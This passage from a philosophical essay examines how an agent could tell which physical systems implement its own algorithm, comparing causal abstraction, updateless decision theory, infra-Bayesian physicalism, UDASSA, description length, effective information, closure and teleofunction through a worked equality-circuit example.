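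This reply needs a limit, because in a single decision with two options, any yes-or-no fact about the world matches either the agent's output or its opposite. If such a match were enough for control, the agent would control whether it rained last Tuesday. The rule has to hold over a range of inputs, including ones that never occur. Chalmers used the same requirement against Putnam's rock.

MacAskill's sign example introduces his broader worry about implementation. Most accounts of implementation map physical states to computational ones, and many mappings are usually available. If a physical process underlying part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's algorithm, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy. The agent would then count economic effects unrelated to its choice as results of that choice.

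Causal abstraction excludes most such cases if we fix in advance how to read inputs and outputs, because the economy doesn't receive the agent's inputs or give its answers. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't change this, since it applies only to networks that already solve the task. But if we could choose how to read the economy's inputs and outputs afterwards, causal abstraction would no longer exclude these cases.

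### Facts that depend on a stated mapping

A natural reply to MacAskill is that implementation becomes objective once we state everything it depends on, namely which translations we allow, which interventions the match must survive, how much error we tolerate, and how to read the inputs and outputs. Whether the foreign calculator adds is then a matter of fact. Similarly, a passenger's speed may be 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and zero relative to the train, and both are facts.

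Treating implementation as relative to a mapping answers the claim that everything is a matter of interpretation. But a bet on the passenger's speed has to specify what the speed is measured against, and the agent's question about seeing red doesn't specify a level. MacAskill could accept every fact about implementation relative to a mapping and repeat his objection about the choice of mapping. The agent would then have several facts that support different actions, rather than no fact to act on.

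Geiger and colleagues offer abstraction-under-translation only as a necessary condition for implementation, which leaves room for a further constraint. They mention the view that a system must also represent the right things. On that view, how people in the foreign country use the minus sign might matter. An agent could then look at what its outputs do in the world, but this would help mainly with interpreting its inputs and outputs, which would still be the same for the equality circuit and the table.

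### Starting from the source code

Another reply starts with a program instead of asking what a physical process computes. An agent that follows updateless decision theory already has its own program and tries to prove what the world would do if that program gave a certain output. If the agent can prove that two differently written programs in the world always give the same outputs as its own, it controls both, without needing to find its own text anywhere.

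Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Appel, formalizes this idea. The agent can be completely unsure what some programs output, without even assigning probabilities to the possible outputs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about programs the physical state fixes, and therefore which programs the world runs.

The simplest case has a lamp and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the agent has no idea which.

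- If the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, the physical state fixes the output, and the world runs the program.
- If the lamp is equally likely to be on whatever the output is, we can't conclude that the world runs the program.
- If the lamp is on with a probability of 0.8 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.5.

The last figure is the difference between 0.8 and 0.3. In general, the probability that the program runs is at least the total variation distance between the two physical distributions, which is the most that any event's probability differs between them. Running a program is therefore a matter of degree, so a gradual change in a predictor needn't cause a sudden jump.

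The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal small features that depend on the program. The level of the physical hypothesis therefore matters too. An agent that describes the six machines by their casings and displays may miss copies that it would find by describing their circuits.

The transform can also count a world containing the table as running the equality circuit. Suppose the agent knows that the circuit and the table always give the same answers, but doesn't know what those answers are. Under its hypothesis, the stored answers vary with the circuit's outputs. The table's physical state then fixes those outputs, so the world counts as running the circuit on all sixteen inputs at once, even though nobody has looked anything up. If the agent already knew the answers, they would count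 as fixed in any world, even one with no machines. Kosoy and Appel's theory therefore requires the agent to be uncertain about its own outputs.

They suggest that there may be an objective fact about which programs run, but they leave the question open. The result depends on what the agent already knows, which seems to rule out such a fact. But once an agent has learned a hypothesis, that knowledge is itself part of the physical world, and another agent that knows this should agree about what it implies.

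The fractions for the six machines also stop mattering in this theory. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel propose judging the outcome by the agent's best-off copy. If the agent wants to see red, one copy that sees red is enough, so it doesn't matter whether one machine in five or two in six will see it. They describe this rule as somewhat arbitrary. But their theory implies that running more programs can never make things worse, so an extra copy can't be bad for the agent, however unpleasant its experiences. They find this odd, and one explanation they consider is that something is wrong with the theory.

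### Which source code?

Source code is a sensible starting point for a program that somebody typed, but it contains details at several levels. Geiger and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent is a learning algorithm with many possible implementations, that Adam uses a particular schedule of updates, and that a Python version of Adam must also specify values such as a learning rate. A programmer looking for copies of the Python program would have to decide whether a different learning rate makes it a different program.

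For a trained network, there are at least three candidates for the source code:

- The training script is the only part that describes how the network learns, but running it again from different random weights could produce a network with a different algorithm.
- The program that runs the network, together with the file of weights, reproduces every answer, including the mistakes.
- A short program for the equality task describes what the network does in a way people can understand, but nobody wrote it before someone analysed the network.

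Suppose the agent searches with either the file of weights or the short program. If it looks for identical text, the short program matches none of the six machines, and the file matches the three exact copies, which gives a chance of red of 0/3. If it looks for programs that provably have the same outputs, both match all six machines as long as the network makes no mistakes, and the chance is 2/6. The agent gets 1/5 only if it also compares what happens between input and output, which requires something like causal abstraction.

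Mistakes make the choice harder, because a single wrong answer, on an input that may never come up, can completely change what the agent expects. Suppose the exact copies and the rounded copy wrongly output 0 on the input 1, 0, 1, 0, while the separately trained network and the table output 1. If the agent requires the same outputs on all inputs, only the first four machines now match the file of weights, and the chance of red drops from 2/6 to 0/4. Only the separately trained network and the table match the short program, so an agent using it would be certain to see red, but would exclude the chips that run its own weights.

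Infra-Bayesian physicalism is less fragile here, because it treats each input separately. The mistake would matter only for the input 1, 0, 1, 0, and the machines would still give the same answer for four red objects. But if the agent received that input, it would have to choose again, and only the file of weights, not the short program, would correctly predict its answer.

Kocurek points out that most human agents don't know their decision algorithm, although artificial agents may have access to their source code. He suggests that an agent who doesn't know it can reason about "my decision algorithm, whatever it is", which refers in each possible world to the algorithm the agent uses there. This works well when the agent is uncertain. If it is 70% sure that it uses one function and 30% sure that it uses another, it can weigh the results of both. But the phrase has to refer to a single algorithm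 in each world. In a world where the agent's network runs all three of the equality circuit, the circuit without B1 and the table, the agent can know every relevant fact and still not know which one the phrase refers to.

A defender of the source-code approach could reply that the agent doesn't need to discover its old code, because it can adopt a new decision procedure that has access to its own text. The agent would then know exactly which program it is following, and could search the world for other places that run it. This would work well for a person following written instructions. In a trained network, however, the new procedure exists only as a pattern in the hidden states, produced by the same weights as before. Someone would have to test the network against the written program at a chosen level to find out whether those states carry out the program or only produce its answers.

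## Rules for choosing one level

We have to add a rule to causal abstraction to choose that level. Several fields offer candidates, but most of the people who proposed them were trying to explain systems, not work out which system they themselves were. An agent trying to work that out needs a rule that gives an answer for every machine, and the answer shouldn't depend on who asks.

### The shortest total description

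We could choose the algorithm and map that minimise this sum, counted in bits:

length of the algorithm + length of the map + length of the data they leave unexplained

Without the last term, an algorithm with no variables at all would win. Statisticians call this rule the principle of minimum description length. Geiger and colleagues don't use it to define implementation, but they cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn and generalise in ways that fit it. If training tends to produce short algorithms, a search for short algorithms should often find what the network learned.

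To apply the rule to the equality circuit, we need a way of counting bits. Suppose a table takes one bit per row, and a gate takes four bits for its own four-row table plus enough bits to name its two inputs among the variables already defined. The table of sixteen answers then takes 16 bits and the circuit about 26, so the table is shorter. But if equality is the only gate in our language, we don't need bits to specify the gate, and the circuit is shorter at about 14 bits. If each object can have eight colours instead of two, the table needs 4,096 rows and the circuit is much shorter under both ways of counting.

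However, we can write the coarsest level as a formula instead of a table. The formula compares the pairs, but we don't claim that the network contains those comparisons. It is at most as long as the circuit, and the map doesn't need to specify where B1 and B2 are in the network. So if the data consist only of inputs and outputs, the level without B1 and B2 has the advantage, whichever language we write the descriptions in.

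The circuit can give the shortest total description only if the data include interventions. It takes about 13 bits to specify which of the eight hidden units belong to B1, to B2 or to neither, and a few more to specify the rules for reading them. The circuit then predicts the result of every swap, whereas the coarsest level leaves up to one bit per swap unexplained. After a few dozen recorded swaps, the circuit has saved more bits than it took to describe. If we also record the exact value of every unit, the description eventually has to include the network's own arithmetic. We therefore have to decide which data need explaining before the rule can pick a level.

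Counting the map's length also gives only limited protection against false matches. Written out in full, the map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is enormous, because it assigns a hidden state to every mixture of inputs. But the proof also gives a procedure for finding those states, and in a language that allows searches, that procedure could be a short program. To exclude it, we would have to count running time as well as length.

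### Weighting a location by the program that finds it

An agent might use its own observations as the data and look for the shortest program that produces them. This is the idea behind UDASSA, an approach to self-location that combines a "universal distribution" with an "absolute self-selection assumption". According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list and Paul Christiano appears to have reinvented it in 2011.

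*Summary of UDASSA* defines the universal distribution with a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The weight of a string of bits is the probability that the machine outputs it when given a random program. If we choose programs by flipping a coin for each bit, this is

weight(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x

Under the self-selection assumption, an agent should treat its present moment of experience as a random draw with these weights. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) describes the distribution as a theory of what exists and the assumption as roughly a theory of how we come to know about it.

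A program can produce an agent's data by computing a physical world from its laws, then finding a machine in that world and reading the data from it. The second part, which finds the machine and reads the data, serves as a bridge hypothesis, and each extra bit in it halves the location's weight. A machine that takes 20 more bits to find than another gets about a millionth of the other's weight.

This approach answers the self-locating question directly, but it doesn't pick a level for the equality circuit until we say which string is the agent's experience. If the string contains only inputs and answers, a program can read it off the box of stored answers as easily as off the network. If it also contains the two comparisons, the box is still at no disadvantage, because the program can compute the comparisons itself. By our count, this takes 16 bits, whereas finding B1 and B2 among the network's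 hidden units and reading them takes about 20.

The box would do much worse for a large network. A program that recomputed the hidden states of a billion-weight network would have to contain the weights, so a program that read the states off an existing copy would be far shorter. Even then, the box would have only a very small weight, and only because we put the hidden states into the string.

The weights also depend on the programming language. King and Ravid, in an entry also titled *UDASSA*, note that the approach can differ from a rival way of assigning weights by at most a factor that depends on the rival's complexity. For two languages, the limit depends on the length of a program that translates one into the other, so a 100-bit translator still allows the weights to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. This matters little when predicting a long stream of data, because the limit stays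 fixed while evidence accumulates. But the levels of the equality circuit differ by only a few bits, and no further evidence will separate them.

Bulkier hardware may also be easier to point to, so thickening a computer's wires might increase the weight the approach assigns to it. The approach gives weights to moments of experience but doesn't specify how those moments connect, so an agent about to be copied can't easily derive what it should expect to see next. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, called the approach flawed but useful as a stepping stone. He worried that an AI with this rule built in could never accept that something uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He later abandoned the approach for updateless decision theory.

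### Predicting what the system will do next

We could also turn Geiger and colleagues' standard for good explanations into a rule. Among the algorithms that fit a system, we would prefer the one that best predicts the system's behaviour on inputs we haven't tried, on new versions of the task, and after further training.

We can try this on the thirteen-unit network, because its inputs don't have to be zeros and ones. As before, p and q are the distances within the first and second pairs. For any numbers, the network gives C = 1 unless one distance is more than 199 times the other. The table compares it with three algorithms that all give the right answers for zeros and ones:

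| Inputs | Network | Equality circuit | Rival that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 | Algorithm that keeps p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 200, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row counts against the rival even without an intervention. In the last row, both pairs differ, so the equality circuit gives 1, but the network computes 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which we read as C = 0. The finer algorithm predicts this mistake. Under the rule, we therefore choose the equality circuit if we want a simple algorithm for ordinary numbers, and a more detailed algorithm if we care about extreme numbers.

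Further training might distinguish the four nested circuits, although new inputs don't as long as we write the missing comparisons into the formula for C. Suppose someone retrains the network to report whether the second pair matches. If we know that the network already computes B2, we should expect it to learn this quickly. We would have no reason to expect that from the circuits without B2.

Some evidence suggests that internal variables help predict how language models behave. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and others (2025) found causal variables using only linear maps, and could then predict a model's behavior on changed versions of a task, including versions where other prediction methods could fail. For example, a test of whether a price lies between two bounds might use Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had matched the new input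 to an algorithm it already had.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a good explanation depends on its users' goals and knowledge, which makes the rule hard to use for self-location. An engineer who checks small numbers and one who checks large numbers can both be right to choose different algorithms for the same network. But the number of machines that might be the agent shouldn't change when one engineer replaces the other.

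Counting every possible input could make the choice of level independent of the observer, because how the network responds to an input such as 200, 0, 1, 0 is a fact about the network. But the network's own arithmetic would then predict best, and to get any simpler algorithm we would again have to choose how much error to allow.

The agent could also use its own interests to choose a level. This makes sense for decisions, but it works less well for predicting what the agent will see, because the agent has to know which machines' experiences would count as its own before it can ask which algorithm best predicts its next experience.

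### Levels with more causal information

Some researchers look for a level that stands out because of its own causal structure, whatever anyone wants to know. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information. We set a system to each of its n states with equal probability and measure how much each setting tells us about the next state:

EI = (1/n) × the sum over all states s of D(next state after setting s ‖ average over all settings)

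D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another. Effective information also equals the system's size, log₂ n, multiplied by its effectiveness, which is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successor. The rule is to choose the level with the highest effective information.

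The most detailed level doesn't always have the most effective information. In one of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is only 0.55 bits, because choosing one of the first seven states rather than another doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. If we merge the seven, we get two states that each lead reliably to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Merging states can also raise it in a system without randomness. A network of six AND gates has 2.43 bits, while its best coarse description has 3.

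For the equality circuit, suppose that each variable updates once per step from its parents' previous values and that new random inputs arrive at every step. Treating each level as a model of its own gives these figures:

| Level | Size in bits | Effective information | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit with three-valued comparisons | 8.17 | 3.99 | 0.49 |
| Full circuit | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
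| Without B1, or without B2 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Without both | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

In the full circuit, B1, B2 and C each carry one bit about the previous step, and the random inputs carry none. In the first row, the comparisons also record which of two unequal inputs is larger. This raises the score, although the network never uses that detail to produce its answer. The rule therefore ranks the full circuit above its three simplifications but below a circuit with useless extra detail.

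Part of that result comes from the equal probabilities. Setting a three-valued comparison to each value equally often makes the inputs match a third of the time, whereas random zeros and ones match half the time. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges criticism of the uniform interventions. He argues that a causal analysis shouldn't use observed frequencies, for much the same reason that a trial assigns treatments at random. The results then depend on the mechanism rather than on which inputs it happened to receive.

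In his newer theory, he allows that several levels can receive credit, rather than looking for a single best one. He follows a path from the most detailed level to coarser ones and credits each level with whatever it adds over the one before. One version of the score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is 1 minus degeneracy, so this score equals effectiveness. If we treat leaving out a variable as a step on such a path, the equality circuit loses effectiveness at every step in the table, so no coarser level receives any credit.

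An agent could apply either version to its own network without considering anyone's interests. However, a high score shows only that interventions at that level have distinctive effects. It gives the agent no reason to think that a machine that matches it at that level could be having the agent's experiences.

### Levels that can predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask which levels of a system behave like software, in the sense that we can ignore the hardware below. The Geiger here is Bernhard Geiger, not the philosopher of causal abstraction. Let X be a detailed process and Z a coarser description of it. Z is informationally closed if

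I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

I is mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one variable by knowing another. The condition means that the details of X don't improve our predictions of Z.

Two related conditions, causal closure and computational closure, use causal states, which are sets of pasts that give the same predictions. We can sort pasts by their predictions for Z using either the detailed history or Z's history alone. If the two sortings correspond one to one, Z is causally closed. Z is computationally closed if its causal states, E′, are groupings of the detailed system's causal states, E, so that E′ = f(E) for some function f. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For descriptions that depend only on X's current state, they also prove that these two conditions imply computational closure, but computational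 closure doesn't imply them.

A Hopfield network, which is a network of model neurons, shows how such a level can arise. It stores patterns of activity and tends to settle into the one most like its current state. We can measure how much the current activity overlaps with each stored pattern. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of these overlaps, so we can predict the next overlaps from the current ones without knowing which neurons are active. Recall is therefore closed at the level of patterns.

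But a system can have many closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker that moves at random through a network of communities. The walker's position, its current community and the size of that community are each closed levels. In general, the closed levels form a lattice, an ordering in which levels can branch as well as nest. The lattice runs from the most detailed causal states to a description with only one state. Rosas and colleagues regard the whole lattice as a blueprint of the system and don't choose a level from it.

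All four versions of the equality circuit are closed if we keep the inputs in the description and let new ones arrive at random. The full circuit has eight causal states. Leaving out B1 doesn't change this, because we can work out the first comparison from the second comparison and the coming answer. The same is true of B2. Leaving out both reduces the number to four. By the standard of Rosas and colleagues, three of the four circuits therefore perform the same computation.

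This would help the agent that finds a machine with a part for B2 but none for B1. If the timing also matches, the machine and the full circuit count as equivalent, so the agent doesn't have to choose between those levels. Under the standard, two copies of the same process also count as equivalent, and a stream of pure noise counts as no computation. But the agent still has to choose between eight states and four.

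We could add a rule for choosing one level, such as taking the most detailed closed level. In a physical chip, that level might include every voltage that affects a later voltage. The coarsest level with more than one state would often capture only a small part of what the system does. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers several sciences, also questions how closure relates to the idea that an emergent level is something new. Closure helps with self-location by merging some levels, but it isn't enough to select a single one.

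### What the system is for

In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) use a system's function, in the biological sense, to help decide which computation it performs. A function in this sense is an effect that explains why the system exists, so pumping blood is a function of the heart but making a thumping noise isn't. They first look at the system's own states and structure. If more than one computation fits, they consider what the system is supposed to do in its surroundings, starting with its nearest effects and moving outwards only if necessary.

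One example is a circuit with low, medium and high voltages. It gives a low output if both inputs are low, a high output if both are high, and a medium output otherwise. The circuit computes AND if we group medium with low, OR if we group medium with high, and neither if we keep all three values separate.

They then imagine plankton with the same structure. Each animal has two light sensors. It drifts if both are dark, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. If the system's role is to send the animal to the surface for food, only upward movement matters, and the system computes AND. If its role is to get the animal away from competitors, any active movement serves that purpose, and the system computes OR. The system can also have both functions, in different contexts or at the same time.

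Fresco and colleagues contrast their rule with Piccinini's proposal that a system normally performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all the differences between its inputs and outputs. Piccinini's proposal would favour the version with three values. They reply that systems often don't use all their capacities. A processor's arithmetic unit, for example, usually has more inputs than any single operation needs.

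Suppose training has produced a network like the thirteen-unit one. Each comparison helped to reduce errors, which helps to explain why the units that compute it have their weights. Recording which input is larger never helped with the answer, so the rule favours two-valued comparisons, whereas effective information favoured three-valued ones. The rule also excludes the lamp on the box of stored answers, unless the lamp is useful to somebody.

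The rule also gives a reason to ignore mistakes. If a system can fail to perform its function, a wrong answer can be a malfunction rather than part of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues similarly suggest that if the larger system tends to correct the network's wrong answers, the clean algorithm may serve as an ideal towards which the network moves. But we have to know what that ideal is. If the training data wrongly gave 0 as the answer for 1, 0, 1, 0, training selected the mistake, even though the designer wanted the correct rule.

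Function doesn't settle which nested circuit to choose, because the parts for B1 and B2 have the function of comparing pairs, and the whole network has the function of giving the right answer. Fresco and colleagues allow a system to have a hierarchy of functions, and they developed their rule for choosing between rival groupings of states.

The main objection is that physically identical systems can compute different things. Suppose some of the plankton settle on another continent, where the part of the animal that used the light system's output has stopped using it. According to Fresco and colleagues, the light system no longer computes anything, although it hasn't changed internally. They also say it doesn't gain a new function merely because a part that appeared by chance uses its output, even if that part is physically identical to one that evolved. They accept both conclusions, and reply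 that a system can gain a function over time if its effects keep benefiting the animal.

This is a reasonable way to explain organisms, but a strange way for an agent to locate itself. If people stopped reading its outputs, it might stop computing and so no longer be anywhere. If a chip acquired the same weights by accident, it would receive the same inputs and conclude, like the agent, that training had produced it. The agent can't use its history to tell which of the two it is unless it already knows which history is its own.

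### Spreading weight over the levels

Instead of choosing one level, the agent could average over all of them:

P(red) = the sum over all levels of (weight of the level × chance of red at that level)

The weights could express the agent's confidence that each level is correct. This assumes that one of them is correct, and it leads to an odd kind of learning. Suppose the agent knows that a network will see blue and a lookup table will see red. It assigns probability 1/2 to the view that the table counts as a copy, so its chance of seeing red is 1/4. If it sees red, it becomes certain that the table counts. If it sees blue, its confidence that the table counts falls to 1/3. But it already knew which colour each machine would see, whichever level was correct, so its new confidence reflects its starting weights and no new physical discovery.

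So we need a way to set the starting weights. Equal weights depend on how the agent lists the levels, as the example with six machines showed. We could give each level a weight of 2^(−length of its description), but then the weights would again depend on the choice of language. We could use each level's causal contribution in Hoel's newer theory, but then we would need a reason to treat causal contributions as probabilities.

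Alternatively, the weights could express how much the agent cares about the machines that match it at each level. Then no fact would have to determine the weights, just as no fact has to determine the agent's other goals. This may be enough for an agent to decide whom to help, but not how strongly to expect red, unless expecting something is also a way of caring about it.

Whichever weights it uses, the agent needs a list of levels. People usually draw up such lists by guessing algorithms. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level system alone. They assume that the low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. If A is the table of which variables directly affect which, this means that

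A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

Q records which variables feed into each factor, and R records which variables each factor feeds. The symbol ⋄ stands for a matrix product with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. One variable therefore affects another exactly when it feeds into some factor that feeds the other.

Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a high-level model that is a uniform transformation of the low-level one. This is one of the weaker notions of abstraction, stricter than an exact transformation but looser than the notions Beckers and Halpern reached by further limiting how we may match interventions. Saulus and colleagues also prove that the model is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it up to simple changes in how we express the factors. The proof needs an anchor assumption, which is roughly that each factor has some low-level variables that influence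 it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences. We don't have to know in advance which variables these are. Saulus and colleagues tested the theory on simulated systems with known abstractions, and examined what the method learned from a network that does arithmetic.

We can see the assumption's effect by factoring the thirteen-unit network's wiring by hand, which gives five factors. Two can carry the differences within the pairs, two can carry the distances p and q, and one can carry the final weighted sum. All five have anchors. The anchors for p include the two units that compute it and the unit in the second hidden layer that copies it. If we removed the units that copy p and q, every unit left in that layer would depend on both distances. One factor could then replace the two for p and q, and the model would no longer contain the separate comparisons.

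Trained networks seldom have such tidy wiring. Almost every unit in a layer usually has some influence on every unit in the next, so counting every connection puts the whole layer in one factor. To get smaller factors, someone would have to decide which weak connections to ignore, and that decision would affect which level is chosen.

Even in the thirteen-unit network, the factors don't give us the equality circuit, because they keep the distances that the circuit reduces to "same" or "different". For zeros and ones, the circuit and the table of sixteen answers are both still exact abstractions of the five-factor model. Identifiability means the data point to one model of the assumed kind, but it doesn't make the coarser models false. The agent would still have to decide whether its algorithm compares distances or only checks whether two things are equal.
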